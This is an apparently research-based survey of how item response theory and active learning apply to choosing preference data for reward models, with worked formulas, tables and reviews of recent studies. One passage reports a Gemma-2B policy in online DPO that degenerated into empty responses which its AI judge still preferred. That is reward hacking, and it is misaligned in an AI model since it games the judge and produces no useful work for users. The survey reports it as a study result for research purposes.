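| Respondent | Item | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A response | A rival response to the same prompt | The rival's reward | How strongly choices on the prompt depend on the reward gap |
| A human rater or AI judge | A pair of responses | How close the pair is to a tie | Usually a property of the rater: how closely their choices follow the shared preference |
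| A reward model | A labelled pair | The ability at which the success curve reaches its midpoint | How sharply agreement with the label rises with ability |
| A response | A rubric criterion | The quality that gives an even chance of meeting the criterion | How sharply the criterion separates better responses from worse ones |

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models the log-odds that judge j prefers the response labelled A in pair i as a_j q_i + b_j. Here q_i is the direction and strength of the judges' shared preference, a_j is the judge's discrimination, and b_j is the judge's tendency to pick A regardless of its content. Mathematically, judges take the role of items in the two-parameter model, each with a slope and an intercept, and pairs take the role of respondents, each with a single number. Ranking by discrimination in this model therefore ranks judges rather than pairs.

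The reward-model version is the closest to ordinary benchmark practice, and Land and Bikel used it to find mislabelled pairs. It requires mostly correct labels and assumes that a single ability describes each reward model. Land and Bikel found that reward models tend to do better than their own average on preference benchmarks and worse on factual multiple-choice questions. The differences were modest, typically 0.2 to 0.5 of the standard deviation between models. They also suggest that pairs with no clear winner, which make poor benchmark items, may still be usable for training because the noise averages out over many examples.

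In the rubric version, a judge checks each response against a list of criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) then estimates the response's quality from the results, just as IRT estimates a student's ability from test answers.

In preference learning, "a difficult, highly discriminating prompt" has no single meaning. A pair of responses can be hard for raters to compare because they are equally good, or hard for reward models because the better one looks worse.

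### Why comparisons cannot reveal a prompt's difficulty

More data can't recover the difficulty term that cancelled out of the derivation, because adding a constant to every reward on a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that this holds even when the constant differs from prompt to prompt. For example, we could add 10 to every reward on tax questions and subtract 5 from every reward on gift questions, and the model would fit every label as well as before.

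A linear reward model calculates r = w · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of numerical features of the prompt x and response y, and w is a list of weights. Liu, Shi and Sun note that comparisons can determine only those directions of w that affect reward differences. A feature such as "the prompt is about tax" has the same value for both responses, so it doesn't affect the reward difference, and the labels provide no evidence about its weight. The weight's final value comes from its starting value or from a penalty on large weights.

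One remedy is to ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts. The two constants then no longer cancel, and a chain of such comparisons can put all the prompts on one scale, leaving only one overall constant undetermined. Sun, Shen and Ton see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to the same prompt. But an annotator needs some rule to decide whether a gift recommendation is better than an explanation of tax law, and the resulting scale will depend on that rule. Another remedy is to judge all responses against shared criteria. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) does this to set both the offset and the scale for each search query.

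### Two explanations for an even split

The slope creates a second identification problem. A prompt with a slope of 1 and a reward gap of 2 gives the better response an 88% chance of winning, and so does a prompt with a slope of 2 and a gap of 1. However many labels we collect on one pair, they determine only the product of slope and gap.

This matters most when the labels split evenly. The product is then zero, either because the responses are equally good or because the slope is zero and the labels on this prompt are unrelated to reward. In the first case, the labels are useful evidence that the reward model should score the two responses equally. In the second, they provide no evidence about the rewards. A rule that selects pairs with a predicted probability near 50% doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

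Several kinds of extra data help to distinguish them, though each settles only part of the question.

Comparing several pairs of responses to the same prompt can help show whether an even vote split reflects a tie or a zero slope. If other pairs produce lopsided votes, the slope can't be zero, so the even split was probably a tie. If every pair splits evenly, both explanations remain possible. More pairs also can't determine the size of the slope, because doubling all the rewards on a prompt and halving its slope leaves the predicted votes unchanged.

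Asking the same raters twice can help explain an even split. Suppose ten people split five to five. If each person gives the same answer a week later, the split reflects firm preferences that differ between people, not a tie or noise, and no single reward can describe those preferences. If their answers change at random, the cause could still be either a tie or a zero slope.

When all prompts share one reward function with a single set of weights, labels from the other prompts can be used to predict the reward gap between two responses to this one. If the predicted gap is 2 on each of 20 pairs, the favoured response should win about 88% of the time. If it wins only 11 of the 20, the estimated slope is 0.1. Analysts still have to fix the overall scale, for example by setting the average slope to 1. The estimate also depends on the features. If people choose on factual accuracy and the features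 don't capture it, their labels will look random and a good prompt will get a low slope.

#### Response times

The time a person takes to choose is a separate source of information about their preference. Psychologists often model a choice between two options as a diffusion process, in which noisy evidence drifts towards the better option at an average speed equal to the reward gap. The person answers when the evidence reaches one of two barriers. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) includes a separate parameter for the barrier, which reflects the person's caution and the nature of the task.

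If the gap is v and the barriers are at +c and −c, the better option wins with probability σ(2cv), so 2c acts as the slope. The average time to answer is (c/v) tanh(cv). If each choice is scored +1 for the better option and −1 for the other, the average score is tanh(cv), and dividing it by the average time gives v/c. The choices alone determine cv, so choices and times together determine both c and v.

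For example, a person with a barrier of 0.5 and a gap of 2 picks the better option 88% of the time, as does a person with a barrier of 1 and a gap of 1, but the second person takes four times as long on average. At an exact tie, the average time is c², the square of the barrier. So when people split evenly, long deliberation suggests a real tie, while very quick answers suggest that they weren't weighing the responses.

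Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, fix the barrier at 0.5 and recover the gap from the ratio of average choice to average time. They tested the idea on 42 people choosing between foods. Given 16 example choices from people unlike those in its training data, their model predicted further choices with 70.5% accuracy with response times and 63.1% without them.

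Comparing two long answers, however, takes much more reading than choosing between snacks. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) warn in *ResponseRank* that response times also reflect the annotator's usual speed and the complexity of the task. Their method therefore ranks comparisons by speed only within groups expected to be similar, such as comparisons by the same annotator. With simulated response times, it matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data. Their language-model experiment measured preference strength by agreement between annotators instead of response time, so it doesn't show that response times would work.

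### The Fisher information of a comparison

Once we have a model of the labels, we can calculate how much one more comparison should tell us about the reward model's weights. Consider a reward with one feature and one weight w. If the two responses differ by d on that feature, the reward gap is wd and the first response wins with probability p = σ(wd). The slope of this probability with respect to w is d p(1 − p). Putting it into the general formula for Fisher information, the squared slope divided by the variance p(1 − p), gives

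I(w) = d² p(1 − p)

With many features, d becomes a vector of differences and d² becomes the matrix ddᵀ. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives this general form and applies it to the final layer of a neural reward model.

The formula closely resembles a²P(1 − P), the information that a test item provides about ability. Each comparison is a two-parameter item with a difficulty of zero, with the unknown weight as the ability and the feature difference as the discrimination. A "discriminating" pair is therefore one whose responses differ a lot on the features that the model scores.

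If the weight is 1, the feature difference equals the reward gap.

| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The near-tie has by far the noisiest outcome but provides the least information, because two responses that barely differ on the feature can't show how much it matters. At a gap of 6, the feature difference is large, but the outcome is almost certain in advance. Shen and colleagues compare this to a match between a world chess champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. Information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the weaker response still wins one time in twelve.

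The usual advice to label the pairs that the model is least sure about is right when the size of the feature difference is fixed. The total information from a comparison is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared feature differences, where p is the predicted probability that the first response is preferred, and p(1 − p) is largest at a tie. With several features, two responses can differ a great deal and still be tied. Suppose a reward model scores detail and brevity, each with a weight of 1. If one response is 2 points higher on detail and 2 points lower on brevity than the other, the differences cancel and the gap in reward is zero. If it is 2 points higher on both, the gap is 4. The squared differences add up to 8 in both cases, but the total information is 2 for the tied pair and only 0.14 for the other.

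The tied pair shows how people trade detail against brevity, while the lopsided pair shows how much the two matter together. A team that labelled only tied pairs like this one would estimate the ratio of the weights well but their overall size poorly.

A prompt-specific slope a multiplies the information by a² and also changes p. With a feature difference of 2 and a weight of 1, the information is 0.42 at a slope of 1 and 0.20 at a slope of 0.5. At a slope of 0, the information is zero, even though the outcome is as uncertain as possible. Assuming a slope of 1 for every prompt therefore overestimates the information from prompts whose labels are mostly noise.

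The calculation has to use the current estimate of the weights to predict p, so it can be very inaccurate early in training. It also treats the features as fixed, although training a whole neural network changes them.

### When raters differ in reliability

The slope can be a property of the annotator as well as of the prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton derive the Bradley–Terry model for annotation by assuming that each response has a true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between the biases for two responses follows a standard logistic distribution. If the biases are twice as spread out, the slope halves. This is equivalent to rescaling the rewards only if the spread changes equally for all annotators and prompts.

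*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates a slope for each AI judge along with the quality of the models it compares. Judges with low slopes count for less. The method gives each judge one slope for all tasks, so it can't represent a judge that is good at assessing code but poor at assessing poetry. *Who can we trust?* (2026) tests a version with a separate slope for each judge on each aspect of quality.

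An annotator can be unreliable without having a low slope. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator either considers a pair carefully or flips a coin. At a gap of 2, a rater who is always careful but has a slope of 0.5 picks the better response 73% of the time, while one who has a slope of 1 but flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs picks it 80% of the time. At a gap of 6, the careful rater is more accurate, at 95% compared with 90%. The coin flips keep the second rater's probability of choosing either response between 10% and 90%, like the floor and ceiling in the four-parameter model. Very easy pairs are therefore a good test of attention, although they provide little information about the reward model's weights.

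Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether each rater's answers are consistent with one another, because preference comparisons usually have no correct label and comparing raters with an expert penalises those who have different tastes. This check catches random answers but not a consistent bad habit, such as always choosing the longer response.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use the Dawid–Skene model from 1979. It gives each rater a table with the probability of answering "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true preference. The algorithm alternates between inferring the true preferences from the raters' answers and tables, and updating the tables from those preferences. DPO training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. Huang and colleagues argue that this doesn't unfairly penalise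 raters who received many ambiguous pairs. But it can only partly protect them, because the tables don't account for a pair's difficulty. The method also assumes that each pair has one true preference, and it gives less weight to pairs on which careful people disagree.

Without an outside standard, all these methods can measure reliability only by agreement among judges. If most judges favour long answers, the estimated shared preference will too, and a judge who ignores length will get a low slope.

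Correcting for raters can also reduce a reward model's prediction error without changing how often it ranks pairs correctly. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a slope and an offset to each of 1,394 people who had rated responses from 0 to 100, and pulled these estimates towards the average when a person had few ratings. The error in predicting a person's ratings fell by 8.6%, and the Bradley–Terry loss on unseen pairs fell by 5.7%. The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%, because multiplying all of a person's predicted scores by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change their order.

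### Labels without a stable preference

A more basic objection is that some labels don't express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot responses, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

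They found 683 cases in which a PRISM annotator had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice, and in 20% of them the ratings differed by at least 15 points. Of these inconsistent cases, 44 involved identical text, and the researchers classified 57% of the 44 as non-attitudes. The 57% is a share of repeats they had already selected for being inconsistent, not of all labels.

The evidence also comes from ratings, and a person can use a 100-point scale erratically and still know which of two responses is better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses may be easier. There is less direct evidence on comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged pairs of responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every pair had the same odds and there were no ties, people would have picked their usual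 favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, compared with 50% by chance. The project tested its models only on pairs where the annotator had called one response "much better", because milder preferences were less consistent.

Defenders of standard practice can reply that the Bradley–Terry model describes this kind of noise. On this view, someone who chooses A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and a non-attitude is a slope of zero. Models with extra parameters for raters and items could then account for the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available but argue that they can't distinguish a weak preference from an answer that depends on wording or presentation order.

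The reply works if the answers are purely random and there are enough repeated labels to estimate the slope. It fails if answers shift systematically with the wording, unless the model includes a term for wording and the data include different wordings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one annotator gave two differently worded requests for sabotaging a nuclear reactor scores of 100 and 0. Fitting a low slope would treat that difference as noise, when it may be a predictable response to the wording.

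Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the others, and that removing the inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results. The difference in ratings could also arise because people who rate almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent. It is still unknown whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

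### Has anyone selected reward-model data this way?

No published study appears to have fitted difficulty and discrimination to prompts and then used them to choose a reward model's training data. The closest is *Aligning Teacher with Student Preferences for Tailored Training Data Generation* (2024), which fits the two-parameter model to questions and keeps the 40 with the highest discrimination. It then scores a teacher model's explanations by how well they help a student model on those questions. The 40 questions gave the same best explanation as the full validation set in 93.3% of cases and the same worst one in 86.7%. Here again, the selected questions are used as a short test in place of a long one, so the result doesn't show that discriminating questions make good training data.

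Cost may be one reason for the gap. Estimating a prompt's slope takes several pairs and several labels on each. Banerjee's group estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30. At that price, labeling five pairs with four raters each would cost $26 per prompt, before anyone knew whether the prompt was worth using.

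## Choosing which comparisons to send for labelling

Active learning uses the current reward model to predict how useful it would be to label each pair, so it does not require estimating a slope for every prompt. A team can score tens of thousands of pairs and pay for labels on only a few hundred.

### The active-learning loop

The experiments of Shen and colleagues follow the usual pattern. The loop starts with a reward model trained on a small labelled set, and each round then has four steps:

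1. Build a pool of unlabelled pairs. Shen's group drew 500 prompts at random with ten responses to each. That makes 45 pairs per prompt and 22,500 in all, of which they kept a random 20,000.
2. Score every pair in the pool with a rule that uses the current reward model.
3. Send the highest-scoring pairs to an annotator. The batches contained between 125 and 1,000 pairs.
4. Add the new labels to the old ones, retrain the reward model and start again.

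Retraining after every label would keep the scores up to date, but the annotators would spend much of their time waiting. Shen's group could retrain often because their reward model was a small network on top of fixed embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. Retraining it on 10,000 labels took a few minutes.

### The main scoring rules

In the formulas below, p is the current model's probability that the first response wins, and d is the list of differences between the two responses' features.

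A simple and widely used rule is predictive entropy, which measures how unpredictable the label is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit at p = 50% and about 0.47 bits at 90%, so the rule always favours the pairs closest to 50–50.

The maximum-difference rule scores each pair by |r1 − r2|, the size of the predicted reward gap, so it selects pairs in which the model rates one response very high and the other very low. This makes some sense if the aim is to find excellent responses, and it can also expose the model's confident mistakes.

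D-optimal design comes from the statistics of planning experiments. It chooses the batch of pairs that maximises

det( Σ p(1 − p) ddᵀ )

where the sum is the Fisher information of the whole batch about the reward model's weights. The determinant turns this matrix into a single number. The larger it is, the smaller the region of weights that remain plausible after labelling. If the batch contains no information about some feature, the determinant is zero, so the rule has to cover all the features.

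A "past-aware" version adds the information H from labels already collected. One more pair then multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) dᵀH⁻¹d

The last part, dᵀH⁻¹d, is the variance of the model's estimate of the reward gap. A pair therefore scores well if its label is hard to predict and its estimated reward gap has high variance.

Finding the best 500 pairs out of 20,000 would require checking far too many combinations. Shen's group instead calculated how much each pair affects the determinant for the whole pool and chose the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast, but it scores each pair separately, so a batch can contain near-duplicates.

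#### Three rules, three choices

Suppose a reward model scores responses on detail and accuracy, and currently gives each a weight of 1. Based on the labels so far, the standard error is 0.2 for the weight on detail and 0.4 for the weight on accuracy, and the errors in the two estimates are independent. The pool contains four pairs.

| Pair | Difference in detail | Difference in accuracy | Reward gap | Entropy (bits) | Growth in determinant |
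|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.4% |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.53 | 6.7% |
| D | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 5.9% |

Entropy sampling picks pair A, whose responses are almost identical. The maximum-difference rule picks B, where the better response will win 99.8% of the time. Past-aware D-optimal design picks C because its responses differ only in accuracy, and accuracy has the less certain of the two weights. By the D-optimal criterion, a label on C is worth more than 100 times as much as one on A.

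#### Bayesian disagreement

Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) uses several reward models that all fit the existing labels. Its score is

H(average of the models' p) − average of the models' H(p)

Suppose two models both predict 50% for a pair. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each model's own prediction, so the score is zero. The label can't show which model is right, because both make the same prediction. If one model predicts 90% for another pair and the other predicts 10%, the average is still 50%, but each model's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the score is 0.53. Entropy sampling gives these two pairs the same score.

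BALD and D-optimal design are closely related. If the plausible weights follow a bell curve, the curve's entropy depends on the determinant of its covariance matrix, so minimizing that entropy amounts to D-optimal design. In the pool above, BALD also picks C.

Getting the set of plausible models is difficult in practice because training ten networks takes ten times as much compute as training one. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) track uncertainty only within a small subspace of the network's weights, from which they can draw as many models as they like. On simulated control tasks, their method matched or beat four other ways of estimating uncertainty with the same number of labels. They did not test it on language models.

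#### Choosing the rater as well

With several raters, a team can also choose whom to ask. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) gives each rater a slope β, called rationality. A label from that rater adds β²p(1 − p)ddᵀ to the information matrix, where p = σ(β × reward gap). β has the same role here as discrimination has in the information formula for a test item. At each step, the algorithm searches all combinations of comparison and rater for the one that most increases the matrix's determinant.

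A less reliable rater is sometimes the better choice. For a gap of 0.5 and a feature difference of 1, a rater with a slope of 2 provides 0.79 units of information and one with a slope of 1 provides 0.24. For a gap of 2, the figures are 0.07 and 0.10 respectively. In the second case, the more reliable rater will almost certainly choose the better response, so the label adds little information, while the other rater's occasional errors help show how large the gap is. Liu and colleagues conclude that legal questions, for example, should not go only to lawyers. That advice depends heavily on whether people err more often when the gap is smaller, as they do in the model. A layperson who doesn't understand the question may prefer the more confident answer.

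### Testing D-optimal design

Shen's group compared eight methods, including all the rules above except the choice of rater. They used two datasets of prompts from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model served as the annotator. The group judged each trained reward model by how well it ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and by the quality of the response it ranked first.

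D-optimal design treats the features as fixed, but a neural network learns its features during training. The researchers therefore applied the rule to the network's last layer, which multiplies each of 64 learned features by a weight and adds up the results. After each batch they retrained the whole network, which changed the features.

The two D-optimal rules, with and without past data, performed best and varied least between runs. They also improved with smaller batches, while the other methods showed no clear trend. Shen and colleagues suggest that the last-layer approach works because embeddings from large language models are already close to linear in the qualities that matter. They expect it to fail if the embeddings are poor, since a difference that the features don't capture can't influence the choice.

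#### Comparing responses to different prompts

In a second set of experiments, the pool contained pairs of responses to different prompts. In most cases this improved every method, and entropy sampling improved the most, probably because two responses to the same prompt with nearly equal rewards are often similar texts, like pair A. Responses to different prompts can have equal rewards and still differ greatly, so a near-tie between them is more informative.

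The simulated annotator could easily compare responses to different prompts because a reward model gives every response a number, but human annotators would need a rule for such comparisons. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach requires a single reward scale across prompts, and that what the model learns about one prompt may not transfer to another.

### Labelling pairs whose winner is still unsettled

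D-optimal design selects comparisons so that all the weights can be estimated accurately. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels if the aim is to know which response in each pair is better, because once the winner is clear, there is no need to estimate the margin more precisely.

The pool of four pairs shows the difference. An interval of two standard errors either side of the estimated gap gives the following ranges.

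| Pair | Plausible reward gap | Winner settled? | Zhao and Jun's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.09 to 0.09 | No | 0.09 |
| B | 3.3 to 8.7 | Yes | −3.3 |
| C | 0.4 to 3.6 | Yes | −0.4 |
| D | −0.5 to 1.5 | No | 0.5 |

Selecting the pair with the widest interval would give B, and D-optimal design gave C, but the winner is already clear in both pairs. Zhao and Jun score a pair by half the width of its interval minus the size of its estimated gap, which is how much the interval would have to shrink on each side to exclude zero. Their rule gives D, so each of the four pairs in the pool is selected by a different rule.

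This rule is a simplified version of a more formal design. If the true gaps were known, the best plan would divide the labels among the pairs so as to minimise

the largest value, over all pairs, of (standard error of the gap) / |gap|

Dividing each pair's uncertainty by its gap directs labels to pairs whose uncertainty is large relative to the gap, whereas ordinary designs for reducing the widest interval use only the uncertainty. Since the true gaps are unknown, the full algorithm works in rounds. In each round it estimates the gaps, drops the pairs that are clearly settled and concentrates on the rest with a stricter target. At the end it collects a new set of labels for the same comparisons, because its statistical guarantee applies only to labels chosen without reference to earlier answers.

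#### How many labels this could save

Zhao and Jun prove that the saving can be large. Suppose there are k features and k pairs, each pair testing one feature. All the gaps are 1 except one small gap, ε. Reducing the widest interval spreads the labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows in proportion to k/ε². Their simple rule stops labelling the easy pairs early, so its total grows in proportion to k + 1/ε². With ten features and a small gap of 0.1, these expressions are 1,000 and 110, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

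They also prove that no method can use far fewer labels than the main term in the full algorithm's label count if the true gaps are moderate. If no gap exceeds 2, that term is at most about 1.2 times the theoretical minimum. If gaps can reach 6, the proof guarantees only that it is within about 50 times the minimum.

The proofs assume that the reward is linear in known features, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that there are no exact ties, and that the team can collect as many independent labels on the same pair as it likes. The last assumption fails for most preference datasets, which have one fixed label per pair.

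On Anthropic's human-labelled data, reward models trained on pairs chosen by the simple rule were still more accurate on unseen pairs than models trained using five alternatives, including random choice, entropy-style sampling and D-optimal design. These results are averages over 50 runs with batches of 50 labels. D-optimal design did well at first and then levelled off, while sampling near 50–50 started slowly and eventually caught up. Zhao and Jun measured the gain as accuracy at a given number of labels, not as a percentage of labels saved. They also had the trained reward models choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models scored the responses chosen under the simple rule higher on average, but the advantage over D-optimal design was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

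A further objection is that the goal of identifying the better response in every pair treats all pairs as equally important, although choosing the wrong response matters little if the two are almost equally good. Policy training also uses the size of the rewards, not just their order. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the final language model.

### Rules that account for discrimination

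The feature difference and the slope both act like a test item's discrimination. The rules differ in which of them they take into account.

| Rule | Prefers labels near 50–50 | Feature difference | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | Yes | Ignored | Ignored |
| Maximum difference | No, prefers large gaps | Counts only through the gap | Ignored |
| D-optimal design | Yes | Included | Assumed to be 1 |
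| BALD | Yes, if the models disagree | Included through the disagreement | Included only if the models allow it to vary |
| Joint choice of comparison and rater | Yes | Included | Estimated for each group of raters and topic |
| Zhao and Jun's rule | Yes, if the gap is uncertain | Included through the interval's width | Assumed to be 1 |

Entropy sampling uses only the predicted probability p, so it can waste labels on comparisons that no label will settle. If a prompt is so muddled that annotators choose at random, the model learns to predict 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. After 99 more labels, both numbers are the same. Most teams buy only one label per pair, so they wouldn't ask about the same pair 99 times, but entropy sampling would lead them to other pairs from equally muddled prompts.

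The other rules give a comparison a lower score as its labels accumulate. Suppose the two responses differ by 2 on a single feature, whose estimated weight is 0, and the model starts with one unit of information about that weight. The first label would increase the determinant by 100%. After nine labels, another would increase it by 10%, and after 99, by 1%. BALD's score also falls, because the plausible models' predictions all approach 50%.

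Muddled prompts can still mislead D-optimal design. It assumes a slope of 1, so it treats every randomly chosen label as good evidence that the feature doesn't matter. The estimated weight moves towards zero and its standard error shrinks, although the labels contain no information about the weight. Avoiding this requires an estimate of the slope. Liu and colleagues estimate slopes for groups of raters on broad topics, not for single prompts.

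In Zhao and Jun's simulation, the 50–50 rule did much worse than any other method, including random choice, even though the slope was the same everywhere. The simulation had 60 easy pairs, with gaps between 0.61 and 1, and 40 hard pairs, with gaps below 0.1. The responses in each hard pair barely differed, and all the hard pairs differed in the same direction. By the formula above, a label on a typical easy pair carries nearly 40 times as much information as one on a typical hard pair. The rule mostly selected hard pairs, so its labels gave little information about the other directions and left many of the easy pairs unsettled.

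Entropy sampling has done well in a different setting, where teachers rank essays by comparing two at a time. In simulations by Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), reported in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, an entropy rule recovered the ranking best when the judgements had low or moderate noise. At the highest noise level, a rule designed to separate the essays' estimated scores did better. Their model uses no features and gives each essay its own score, so each comparison depends only on one score minus another. The size of the feature difference therefore doesn't vary between pairs, which makes closeness to 50–50 a much better guide to which pairs to label.

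### Random sampling as a competitor

These rules are only worth using if they beat the simplest alternative, labelling pairs at random. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a popular rule and found that it usually did no better than random selection. Their experiments use online DPO, in which the policy generates new responses during training, a judge labels some pairs, and the DPO loss updates the policy.

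The rule first keeps the prompts with the highest response entropy, meaning those where the policy gives its own sampled responses a low probability on average. From these prompts, it then takes the response pairs with the largest gap in the implicit reward that DPO calculates from the policy's probabilities.

Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and outdated reward model, to a strong Skywork reward model and three sizes of GPT-5. The judge that supplied the training labels also evaluated the trained policy. The main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which that judge preferred the trained policy's response to the starting model's.

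Random sampling had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. With GPT-5 models as judges, random sampling did better in all six comparisons. For example, Qwen3-1.7B had a win rate of 85% on harmlessness with random pairs and 66% with selected ones. The selected pairs did better with some of the other judges, but no pattern held across tasks. Oh and colleagues suggest that the policy's own responses are already varied and relevant, so a random sample of them is good training data.

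#### The cost of selection

One cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with the rule and 9 seconds with random sampling. The extra time goes into generating more candidate responses and calculating their probabilities.

Whether the selection step is too expensive depends on who supplies the labels. At the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee's group estimated, 64 human labels would cost about $83 per cycle, and three minutes on one graphics processor would add little to that. If labels came from an AI judge at a cent or two each, skipping the selection and buying more labels would be cheaper.

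#### When selection prevented a collapse

The main exception was Gemma-2B on the harmlessness prompts. Oh and colleagues also tested each policy on seven standard benchmarks for loss of general ability. With random pairs, Gemma-2B's accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points under a safety-focused judge called Beaver and 12.4 points under DeBERTa. With selected pairs, it changed by less than half a point.

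Each average comes from three runs, and the results vary so widely between runs that probably only one or two of them collapsed. In one collapse the paper describes, Gemma-2B's responses became shorter until, after 500 training steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty. The judge still preferred them to the starting model's responses more than 70% of the time.

Selecting pairs did not reliably prevent drops in score. On the general instructions, with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on average with selected pairs but gained 1.1 with random ones. With Skywork as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average with both selected and random pairs.

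### What other comparisons with random sampling found

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule. Its first stage uses entropy to measure how varied the policy's responses are, not how uncertain anyone is about their quality. Its second stage is the maximum-difference rule, which prefers pairs like B, whose outcomes the model already predicts with confidence. Neither stage accounts for which features the pair would test or what earlier labels have shown, so the rule is not based on information in the sense of D-optimal design. No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared, but several other studies compare selection with random sampling.

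*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma et al., 2025) had already found that choosing pairs with large predicted gaps starts well on Llama-2-7B but can then do worse than random sampling. The paper's explanation is that an untrained model is often confidently wrong, so labelling these pairs corrects real mistakes, but that later the model is mostly right about them and learns little from the labels.

Lin and colleagues' own rule is closer to D-optimal design. It replaces the feature difference d with the difference between the two responses' gradients, which describe how each response's implicit reward would change if the policy's weights changed. The rule favours pairs whose gradient differences are unlike those of pairs already labelled, but it leaves out the factor p(1 − p). A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so they train a small set of added weights and compress the gradients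 for those weights to 8,192 numbers.

With 50 labels per round, this rule gave higher average rewards than random sampling for three models on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering long-form questions. However, the same reward model supplied the training labels and scored the final responses, and the tests did not check whether the policies lost other abilities. Lin and colleagues expect the methods to give similar results on very noisy data, and say that the differences tend to shrink with larger models.

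Pairs with large gaps in quality can be useful if the responses come from many sources. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 language models and compared nine ways of pairing them. Their two new rules select pairs that could plausibly differ widely in quality, given the reward model's uncertainty. Training on these pairs produced better reward models and policies than training on random pairs or pairs with the widest uncertainty. It also matched or beat fixed pairing methods with as little as one-sixth of the data. These results may differ from those of Oh's group partly because Melikidze and colleagues could choose between the responses of weak and strong models, while Oh's group had only one policy's responses.

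An AI judge or reward model supplied the labels in Shen's, Lin's and Melikidze's experiments. The evidence from human data is less consistent. Zhao and Jun's rule beat random sampling on Anthropic's data, but Liu and colleagues got a mixed result on PRISM. They divided its annotators into 14 groups and its questions into 22 topics, estimated a slope for each combination, and trained reward models on 5,000 labels. Each reward model then picked one of the two to four responses to each question. The table shows the average score people had given the chosen responses on PRISM's 100-point scale.

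| What the algorithm chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison and rater | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Rater only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Comparison only | 68.4 | 68.4 |

Choosing both did best, but choosing comparisons alone by D-optimal design did slightly worse than choosing at random. The differences are small. Batch size should not affect random selection, yet its scores at the two batch sizes differ by 0.6 points, which is more than the joint method's advantage over random selection with batches of 100.

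## Choosing between small and large reward gaps in labelled data

After labelling, a team still has to choose which pairs to train on, and most selection rules again use the reward gap. Researchers disagree about whether to keep the pairs with small gaps or those with large ones, and groups on both sides have used a tenth of a dataset to match or beat training on all of it. In theory, the most informative gap is about 2.4, but that figure comes from a model too simple to settle the question.

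### How often the worse response wins

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worse response wins with probability σ(−gap). Among 1,000 labels, about 450 would therefore favour the worse response if the gap is 0.2, compared with 47 if the gap is 3. A majority vote would need about 270 annotators to pick the better response 95% of the time at a gap of 0.2, but only one at a gap of 3. Most preference datasets have only one annotator per comparison.

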